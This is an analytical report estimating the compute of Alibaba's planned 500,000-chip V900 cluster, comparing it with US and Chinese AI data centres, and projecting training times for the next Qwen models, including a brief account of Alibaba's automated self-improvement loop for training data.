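Computing capacity per megawatt is another check on the V900 estimate. Abilene has about 1,240 H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and the V900 cluster would have about 890 on the middle estimates. That is slightly more than New Carlisle's 790 and almost twice the 480 at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also projects a new building there that would use Huawei's current Ascend 950DT and works out at only about 270 per megawatt.

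It would be surprising if the V900 delivered more than three times the 950DT's performance per watt, since it is due only months later and probably faces similar manufacturing limits. Either Epoch's power figure for the Huawei building is too high, or the V900 is slower or needs more power than the middle estimates assume.

### Where it would rank

If all 500,000 V900s were running today, the cluster would rank sixth in the world by computing power, using the middle speed estimate. The highest estimate would put it third. The lowest would put it roughly twentieth, based on Epoch AI's list from June. The cluster would rank fourth by IT power, and third by number of chips among the clusters in the table.

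The cluster would have been the largest in the world as recently as March 2026, when New Carlisle reached 686,000 H100 equivalents. But the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A V900 cluster finished in mid-2028 would match a record set more than two years earlier.

By the end of 2027, Epoch's projections put at least nine sites above 670,000:

- Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and both Fairwater sites
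- Microsoft's extension next to Abilene, with 1.5 million
- a Google site called Goodnight, with 2 million
- a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that Meta may be using, with about 2.3 million

At least four more should pass that level during 2028: Hyperion, Google's Fort Wayne site, and the Stargate sites in New Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The V900 cluster would then rank about fourteenth. Even the highest estimate would raise it by only one place, so uncertainty about the chip's speed hardly affects the ranking by 2028.

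US projects can also run late. In June Epoch expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, but it now expects 2.8 million at the end of that year. It had expected Prometheus to pass a million by October 2026, but the site is still well short of that. Even if every project planned for 2028 slipped by a year, a V900 cluster finished at the end of 2028 would rank only about tenth.

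### Is one site the right unit?

Alibaba's limit refers to chips on a single network, a stricter condition than the one Epoch uses to define a site. Epoch generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

On that measure the V900 design looks better. *xAI's Colossus 2*, a 2025 OODA Loop brief, called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", leaving aside Google, which trains across several data centres. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s, together equivalent to 276,000 H100s. The V900 network could connect more than twice as many chips, with about 2.4 times the computing power. Larger US networks have probably gone into use since then, but companies seldom publish how many chips each network connects.

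A large site is also rarely used for just one job. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor all use Colossus 2. The largest single training job in Meta's published tests used 98,000 H100s, with about an eighth of the computing power that Epoch now attributes to Prometheus. Alibaba would probably also divide a V900 cluster among several jobs.

However, one company can use many sites. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to use all of that data centre. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) lists Anthropic as a possible user of another Amazon site, in Mississippi.

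| Site | H100 equivalents for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 818,000 |
| Lake Mariner | 293,000 |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 |
| Madison (possibly) | 214,000 |
| Total | about 1,600,000 |

Even without Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, the total is larger than any single site in the world and about 2.4 times the middle estimate for the V900 cluster.

Some companies also link sites so that they can share work. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, spread a million Trainium2 chips across three states. At 0.6 H100 equivalents each, the chips were equivalent to about 600,000 H100s in October 2025, close to the middle estimate for the V900 cluster. They may never have all trained one model together, since many could have been serving users or running separate experiments.

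Distance matters less for some planned sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) describes a second OpenAI site 20 kilometres from Abilene, with a projected 3.6 million H100 equivalents. The delay over that distance is about 100 microseconds, short enough for averaging gradients.

The number of well-connected chips is the better measure for a single large training run, and the V900 design is competitive by that measure if Alibaba can fill it with chips. Total computing power matters more for an AI company's other work. SpaceX had about 1.4 GW of AI capacity in mid-2026 and wants more than 10 GW in 2027, ChinaTechNews reported. Alibaba Cloud's total of 4 to 6 GW exceeds SpaceX's mid-2026 capacity, but Goldman Sachs estimates that T-Head supplies only about 10% of Alibaba Cloud's computing power, according to 钛媒体. The medium-term target is 50%.

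### Other large Chinese clusters

In September 2025, a year before Alibaba's announcement, Huawei presented the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, with more than 500,000 Ascend 950 chips, and a successor with more than a million. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster was to have 64 supernodes of 8,192 chips each, or 524,288 chips in total, the same number as in three of the possible layouts for Alibaba's network. A cluster of that size would need 512 of the smaller supernodes Huawei now sells.

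Huawei's 500,000-chip cluster would have about 265,000 H100 equivalents, at roughly half an H100 per chip, which is two fifths of the middle estimate for the V900 cluster. Horinger, the Huawei site with the most computing power in Epoch's records, has about 112,000 older chips (910Bs and 910Cs).

Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers, showed its Dawning 8000 in Shanghai in July 2026. The exhibit was a wall of server racks. China Daily called the system China's first domestically produced 100,000-card AI supercluster, but did not give its speed or say where a full system was running. IT168 later made a similar claim about Alibaba's M890 cluster, but included the words "supernode" and "in the cloud", so the two claims don't necessarily conflict.

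The Chinese AI company DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek would use the chips to run models for users and has no current plans to train models on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce.

The table compares these with the largest Chinese sites in Epoch's records with recent figures available. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus that the Chinese data-centre company VNET built, possibly for ByteDance.

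| Site or system | AI chips | H100 equivalents | IT power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | about 160,000 | 123,000 | 221 MW | Running |
| Huawei Horinger | 112,000 | 81,000 | 170 MW | Running |
| Huawei Wuhu | 173,000 | 53,000 | 197 MW | Running |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | – | 48,000 | 118 MW | Running |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | about 210,000 | 32,000 | 169 MW | Running |
| DeepSeek, Inner Mongolia | at least 160,000 | about 80,000 | not published | Under construction |
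| Sugon Dawning 8000 | 100,000 | not published | not published | Exhibited |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperCluster | over 500,000 | about 265,000 | not published | Announced |

A full V900 cluster would have more than five times the computing power of the VNET campus and about 21 times that of Zhangbei. The cluster would be a far larger jump for China than for the United States. Epoch expects the VNET campus to grow to 388,000 H100 equivalents by September 2027, which is more than the V900 cluster would have under the two lowest estimates.

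### How much computing power do the two countries have?

ChinaTalk estimates China's total AI computing power at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. On these figures, one full V900 cluster would equal a quarter to a third of the AI computing power China had.

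The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower share, just over 5%, for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. It excludes smuggled chips and counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so it omits T-Head's. Including T-Head's would change little, because the 560,000 Zhenwu chips delivered by the spring of 2026 would add only about 84,000 H100 equivalents if they were all as fast as an H20.

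The gap in new chip production is even wider. In the third quarter of 2026, the US company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of 500,000 V900s in about a month.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. In that case, Epoch estimates, Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about 100 times. T-Head would have to compete with Huawei for the same Chinese memory.

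## What part would it play in training the next Qwen models?

Alibaba has not said that it will train any particular Qwen model on V900 chips, or on a cluster of a given size. It plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and the main training run for the largest would probably take one to two months on 100,000 V900s. A full cluster of 500,000 would therefore have a lot of capacity left for other work, such as reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers. Alibaba may finish the first of these larger models before it has many V900s.

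### The plan for larger models

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Both have 2.4 trillion parameters in their main part. Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of them for each token and Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Qwen4-Max also has 328 billion "N-gram" parameters, which work as a kind of cache for frequent calculations (Deutscher, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, 2026). Qwen4-Max came first in 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led in the other 12.

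Liu Dayiheng (刘大一恒), who leads the Qwen language-model project, said at Apsara that Qwen4 had started training and that Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 would grow to between 5 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, 网易 reported. The report doesn't give release dates or separate sizes for the two larger models.

Alibaba's announcements mention the models and the cluster close together without connecting them. The Paper reported the plan for larger models with Wu's remarks on AI models, and the 500,000-chip figure with his remarks on chips. The November statement carried by 凤凰网 describes the cluster in one paragraph and Qwen4-Max in the next, without stating that the model will run on the cluster.

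Wu Jiesheng of Alibaba Cloud came closest to stating a purpose. According to IT168, he said that the next supernodes and their 500,000-chip clusters would speed up the large-scale use of recursive self-improvement, which means using a model to improve its own training or that of its successors. The term does not refer to a specific Qwen version.

### What is training on T-Head chips now?

In his prepared remarks on the November earnings call, Eddie Wu said in a single sentence that Qwen was already training its next-generation model on T-Head's chips, according to 中财网's transcript, *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). He didn't name the model or give the number of chips or the stage of training. He later called Qwen4-Max newly released, so "next-generation" most likely means its successor, perhaps Qwen4.5.

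Training has two main stages, and Alibaba could do one on its own chips and the other on Nvidia's. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems.

Wu also said on the call that the vast majority of models from Alibaba, its partners and its customers would in future rely entirely on Chinese chips, "whether pre-training or post-training" (translated), according to 时代财经's *吴泳铭：2027年后阿里绝大部分新增AI芯片将由平头哥和国产芯片供应* (2026). This was a forecast, so we cannot tell from it which stages the current run includes. The chips in use now are probably M890s, because volume production of the V900 has not started.

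Alibaba has said little about the hardware behind its earlier models. It released Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report and without disclosing the model's training data or methods, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. One clue comes from the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which describes a smaller model with an early version of the Qwen4 design. The team wrote new low-level code for most of the layers and tested it on Nvidia GPUs, where it ran two to three times as fast as the previous version in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass. So Alibaba tuned an important part of the design for Nvidia's chips, and would have to do similar work to get the same benefit on Zhenwu chips.

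### Would a 10-trillion-parameter model fit?

The 160 TB needed to train a model with 10 trillion parameters would fit in one V900 supernode. That would leave 61 TB, or about 60 GB per chip, for intermediate results.

The total could be lower. The Qwen Team trained most of its smaller model's parameters with a method called Muon, which normally keeps one running average per parameter where the common method keeps two. If each average takes 4 bytes:

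Common method: 10 trillion × 16 bytes = 160 TB

Muon: 10 trillion × 12 bytes = 120 TB

The N-gram parameters need not take up much of this memory. In the smaller model, the Qwen Team kept them in the ordinary processors' memory and fetched entries shortly before the AI chips used them.

On the M890, the same 160 TB would take at least 18 supernodes of 64 chips. Even a model the size of Qwen4-Max takes 38.4 TB, or 5 supernodes. Experts in different supernodes then have to exchange data over the much slower scale-out network, unless engineers keep each layer within a single supernode. A single V900 supernode would avoid most of this difficulty. The increase from 64 to 1,024 chips per supernode may therefore be more useful for the next Qwen models than the cluster's maximum size.

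### How long would pre-training take?

Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token. For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens of text:

Operations: 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁶

Cluster speed at 40% utilisation: 500,000 × 1.33 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.66 × 10²⁰ a second

Time: 3 × 10²⁶ / 2.66 × 10²⁰ ≈ 1.13 million seconds, or 13 days

With 100,000 chips, the run would take 65 days. A single supernode, which has enough memory for the model, would need about 17 years.

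Judging by recent Qwen models, 500 billion active parameters is probably too many for a 10-trillion-parameter model. Qwen4-Max uses 3% of its main parameters for each token, which would be about 300 billion at that size, and Qwen3.8-Max uses 4%, which would be about 400 billion. The amount of training text is harder to guess because Alibaba does not appear to have published a figure for its newer Max models. It trained Qwen3-Max, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens in 2025.

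The table uses the middle estimate of each chip's speed and 40% utilisation throughout.

| Model and text | Operations | 100,000 M890s | 100,000 V900s | 500,000 V900s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Qwen4-Max: 71 billion active, 40 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 4 days | 18 hours |
| 5 trillion parameters: 150 billion active, 40 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 23 days | 8 days | 1.6 days |
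| 10 trillion parameters: 300 billion active, 100 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 117 days | 39 days | 8 days |
| 10 trillion parameters: 500 billion active, 100 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 195 days | 65 days | 13 days |
| 10 trillion parameters: 500 billion active, 200 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 391 days | 130 days | 26 days |

On these assumptions, Alibaba could train a 5-trillion-parameter model in less than a month on 100,000 M890s, without any V900s. It could also train a 10-trillion-parameter model on the older chips, but that would take about four months or more.

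The formula counts only the work done with the parameters and leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. That work should be fairly small for the new Qwen design during most of pre-training, because only one layer in four compares tokens directly. The others keep a fixed-size running summary.

The chip's speed and the utilisation could change the results much more. For the 13-day example:

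| | 500,000 V900s | 100,000 V900s |
|---|---|---|
| Middle speed, 40% utilisation | 13 days | 65 days |
| Middle speed, 20% utilisation | 26 days | 130 days |
| Lowest speed, 40% utilisation | 52 days | 261 days |
| Lowest speed, 20% utilisation | 104 days | 521 days |

The 20% figure is realistic for a large cluster with a poor network, since Huawei's simulations gave the same figure for 100,000 chips without its newest links. If the V900 is also as slow as the lowest estimate, 100,000 chips would be far too few to train this model in a reasonable time, and Alibaba would need most of the full cluster. Failures would lengthen all these times. If only 75% of the running time were useful, 13 days would become 17.

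GPT-4 and most leading models of 2023 and 2024 were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to public estimates. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 22 days on 100,000 V900s and about 4 days on 500,000.

Alibaba can now train a comparable model with less computation. The Qwen Team's smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion for each token. An earlier Qwen flagship has 397 billion and uses 17 billion. When the team compared the two before post-training, the new model scored higher on 8 of 14 benchmarks and lower on the other 6, by at most 2.6 points. It had about a third as many active parameters and was trained on a third as many tokens, so its training took roughly a ninth of the computation.

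Alibaba could use such savings to build larger models instead of buying fewer chips, and the plan for Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 suggests that it will use at least some of them that way. But going from Qwen4-Max to a 10-trillion-parameter model at the same 3% would multiply the computation per token by only about four.

### Why five times the chips is less than five times as fast

A larger cluster also uses each chip less efficiently. For the model with 300 billion active parameters and a batch of 100 million tokens per step, the arithmetic for one step would take 0.7 seconds on 500,000 chips and 3.4 seconds on 100,000. Averaging the gradients would take about 0.8 seconds in both cases, because each chip sends the same amount of data however many copies of the model there are.

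| | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per step | 3.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Averaging gradients | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Time for 1 million steps | 48 days | 17 days |

If software could not overlap any of the averaging with the arithmetic, five times as many chips would finish only 2.8 times as fast. Even with perfect overlap, the network would limit the larger cluster's speed, because the averaging takes longer than the arithmetic.

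Larger batches would help, because the chips would do more arithmetic between exchanges. The Qwen Team found that its new architecture, combined with Muon, works best with larger batches than the previous design. Starting with small batches and increasing them, a common precaution, brought no benefit and took 18.8% more steps in the team's test. Both findings make a very large cluster more useful, though the team tested them on models far smaller than 10 trillion parameters.

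Using 100,000 to 200,000 V900s for a single pre-training run therefore seems more efficient than using 500,000, unless Alibaba is in a great hurry or the chip is much slower than expected.

### What else would fill the cluster?

**Reinforcement learning** could use a large share of the remaining time. In this part of post-training, the model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In its release notes for Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba highlighted reinforcement learning for tasks in which the model works as an agent.

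Most of the time goes into generating the attempts, which uses the arithmetic units poorly. Suppose that a model with 300 billion active parameters generates 20 trillion tokens at 5% utilisation. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter:

Operations: 2 × 3 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

Time on 500,000 V900s: 1.2 × 10²⁵ / 3.3 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 4.2 days

This is a fifteenth of the operations in the model's pre-training run, but it takes more than half as long. Both the 20 trillion tokens and the 5% are assumptions. The work suits a cluster made of many supernodes, because separate copies of the model can generate attempts independently and need new parameters only occasionally.

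**Experiments** use much of an AI laboratory's computing power, since engineers have to test ideas on small models before they risk a large run. To choose the layers for its new design, the Qwen Team compared three models of 25 billion parameters, each with 3 billion active. Training each model on 480 billion tokens took about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations. One V900 supernode could complete one of these runs in about 4.4 hours at 40% utilisation. With 488 supernodes, the cluster could in theory complete more than 2,600 a day, although models this small would probably not keep a thousand chips busy.

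**Self-improvement** is the use that Wu Jiesheng mentioned. Liu said that Alibaba had already tried it with Qwen3.8-Max, in these steps:

1. The model goes through logs from internal testing and feedback from users to find tasks it does badly.
2. It builds software that produces training data for those tasks.
3. It designs experiments and diagnoses errors in them.
4. It tests the new data on small models.
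5. Data that works goes into the training of the Max model.

The process ran for more than a month and completed 33 useful rounds, or roughly one a day. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that people took no part in it. The new version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 45, up from 40, on an index of model ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The model's score of 58 in August can't be on the same scale, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed the index in between.

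网易 and 李 both attribute the five-point gain to self-improvement combined with other post-training methods, so it is impossible to tell how much the loop contributed. The loop improved the training data of an existing model, but it did not design a new architecture or carry out a full pre-training run.

More chips would let Alibaba run more rounds at once and test the data on larger models. But if each round depends on the previous round's results, they have to run in sequence, and if new tasks come from user feedback, a larger cluster will not supply more of it.

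Alibaba has also used Qwen models to improve other parts of its systems. Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs Qwen3.8-Flash to a new, unfamiliar T-Head chip and raised the output of each running copy by 96%. In a chip-design test, the same model worked for more than 60 hours and shrank the area of one module, a data connection inside a chip, by 42%. Qwen4-Max cut the cost of the models used in data labelling by 10%, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026). These jobs need far fewer chips than training does, but they could make the cluster more productive.

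**Serving customers** could use whatever capacity is left. At one byte per parameter, a finished model with 10 trillion parameters needs 10 TB of memory, slightly more than an M890 supernode's 9.2 TB. It would fit on 47 V900s with almost no room for users' conversations, so in practice each copy would need more chips. Alibaba could shrink the model with a 4-bit format.

Training the next Qwen models will probably take priority on the cluster. Eddie Wu told investors that Alibaba's own models would come before its partners' models for T-Head's best chips (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年*). He also expects computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028. If he is right, Alibaba will easily find work for 500,000 chips, but it will have good reasons to put many of them into separate clusters for different partners.

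### The record of training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have usually trained their models on foreign chips and used Chinese ones for inference, as 凤凰网 noted in its account of Alibaba's November results. Training is harder for a new chip because it needs fast links between chips, software for the backward pass as well as the forward one, and thousands of chips that keep working together.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. Its planned data centre in Inner Mongolia is also meant for inference.

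Chinese companies have also trained models successfully on Chinese chips. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei described training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own chips, at 30% utilisation. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, released GLM-Image, an image generator it trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Baidu and other Chinese developers have also been adapting their models to Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

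Alibaba's position is closer to Huawei's than to DeepSeek's. T-Head's engineers can change the chip's software, and to some extent the next chip, when Qwen's engineers find a problem. DeepSeek depended on another company for both. This makes it plausible that Alibaba can train a large Qwen model on its own chips, as Wu says it is doing. But Huawei's run used just over 1% as many chips as a full V900 cluster has, and its model had a fourteenth as many parameters as Alibaba is aiming for. At Huawei's 30% utilisation, the 13-day run would take 17 days.

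If Alibaba trained a Qwen model from start to finish on Zhenwu chips and published the chip count and utilisation, that would be much stronger evidence than Wu's sentence. DeepSeek's failure also shows why it matters which stage of training uses the chips. Alibaba could truthfully say that it trains on T-Head chips if it used them only for post-training, where generating attempts resembles the inference that Chinese chips already do well.

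### Will the V900 arrive in time?

The V900 will probably come too late for the next Qwen flagship. Volume production starts in the first quarter of 2027, and Wu expects clusters of V900 supernodes to be on sale at scale in the second quarter. Alibaba released its last two Max models about three months apart. At that pace, the next would appear around February 2027, and Alibaba would have to pre-train it on M890s, Nvidia chips or both. A jump to 5 trillion parameters or more could take longer than the last upgrade, which kept the main part of the model the same size.

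Wu expects T-Head's chips to support "ultra-large-scale" training by the first quarter. The V900's design may be capable of that, but there will be few of the chips when production starts. To fill the cluster by mid-2028, Alibaba would need to install 28,000 V900s a month from January. At that rate, it would have 100,000 in the cluster by late April. At half that rate, it would reach 100,000 in early August.

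A pre-training run with 300 billion active parameters and 100 trillion tokens would then take about 39 days. Post-training would add perhaps two or three months. On that schedule, the first flagship Qwen model trained mainly on V900s could come out between late summer and the end of 2027. It might be Qwen5, or Qwen4.5 if Alibaba slows down.

T-Head chips would also give Alibaba more control over its schedule. Wu said the extra capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable", Global Times reported. Alibaba's access to Nvidia chips depends on US rules, which became stricter on the day he spoke. A few hundred thousand V900s in several clusters would reduce that dependence almost as much as a single cluster of 500,000.

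The full cluster would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. If Alibaba kept releasing a Max model every three months, it would have released about six more by then.
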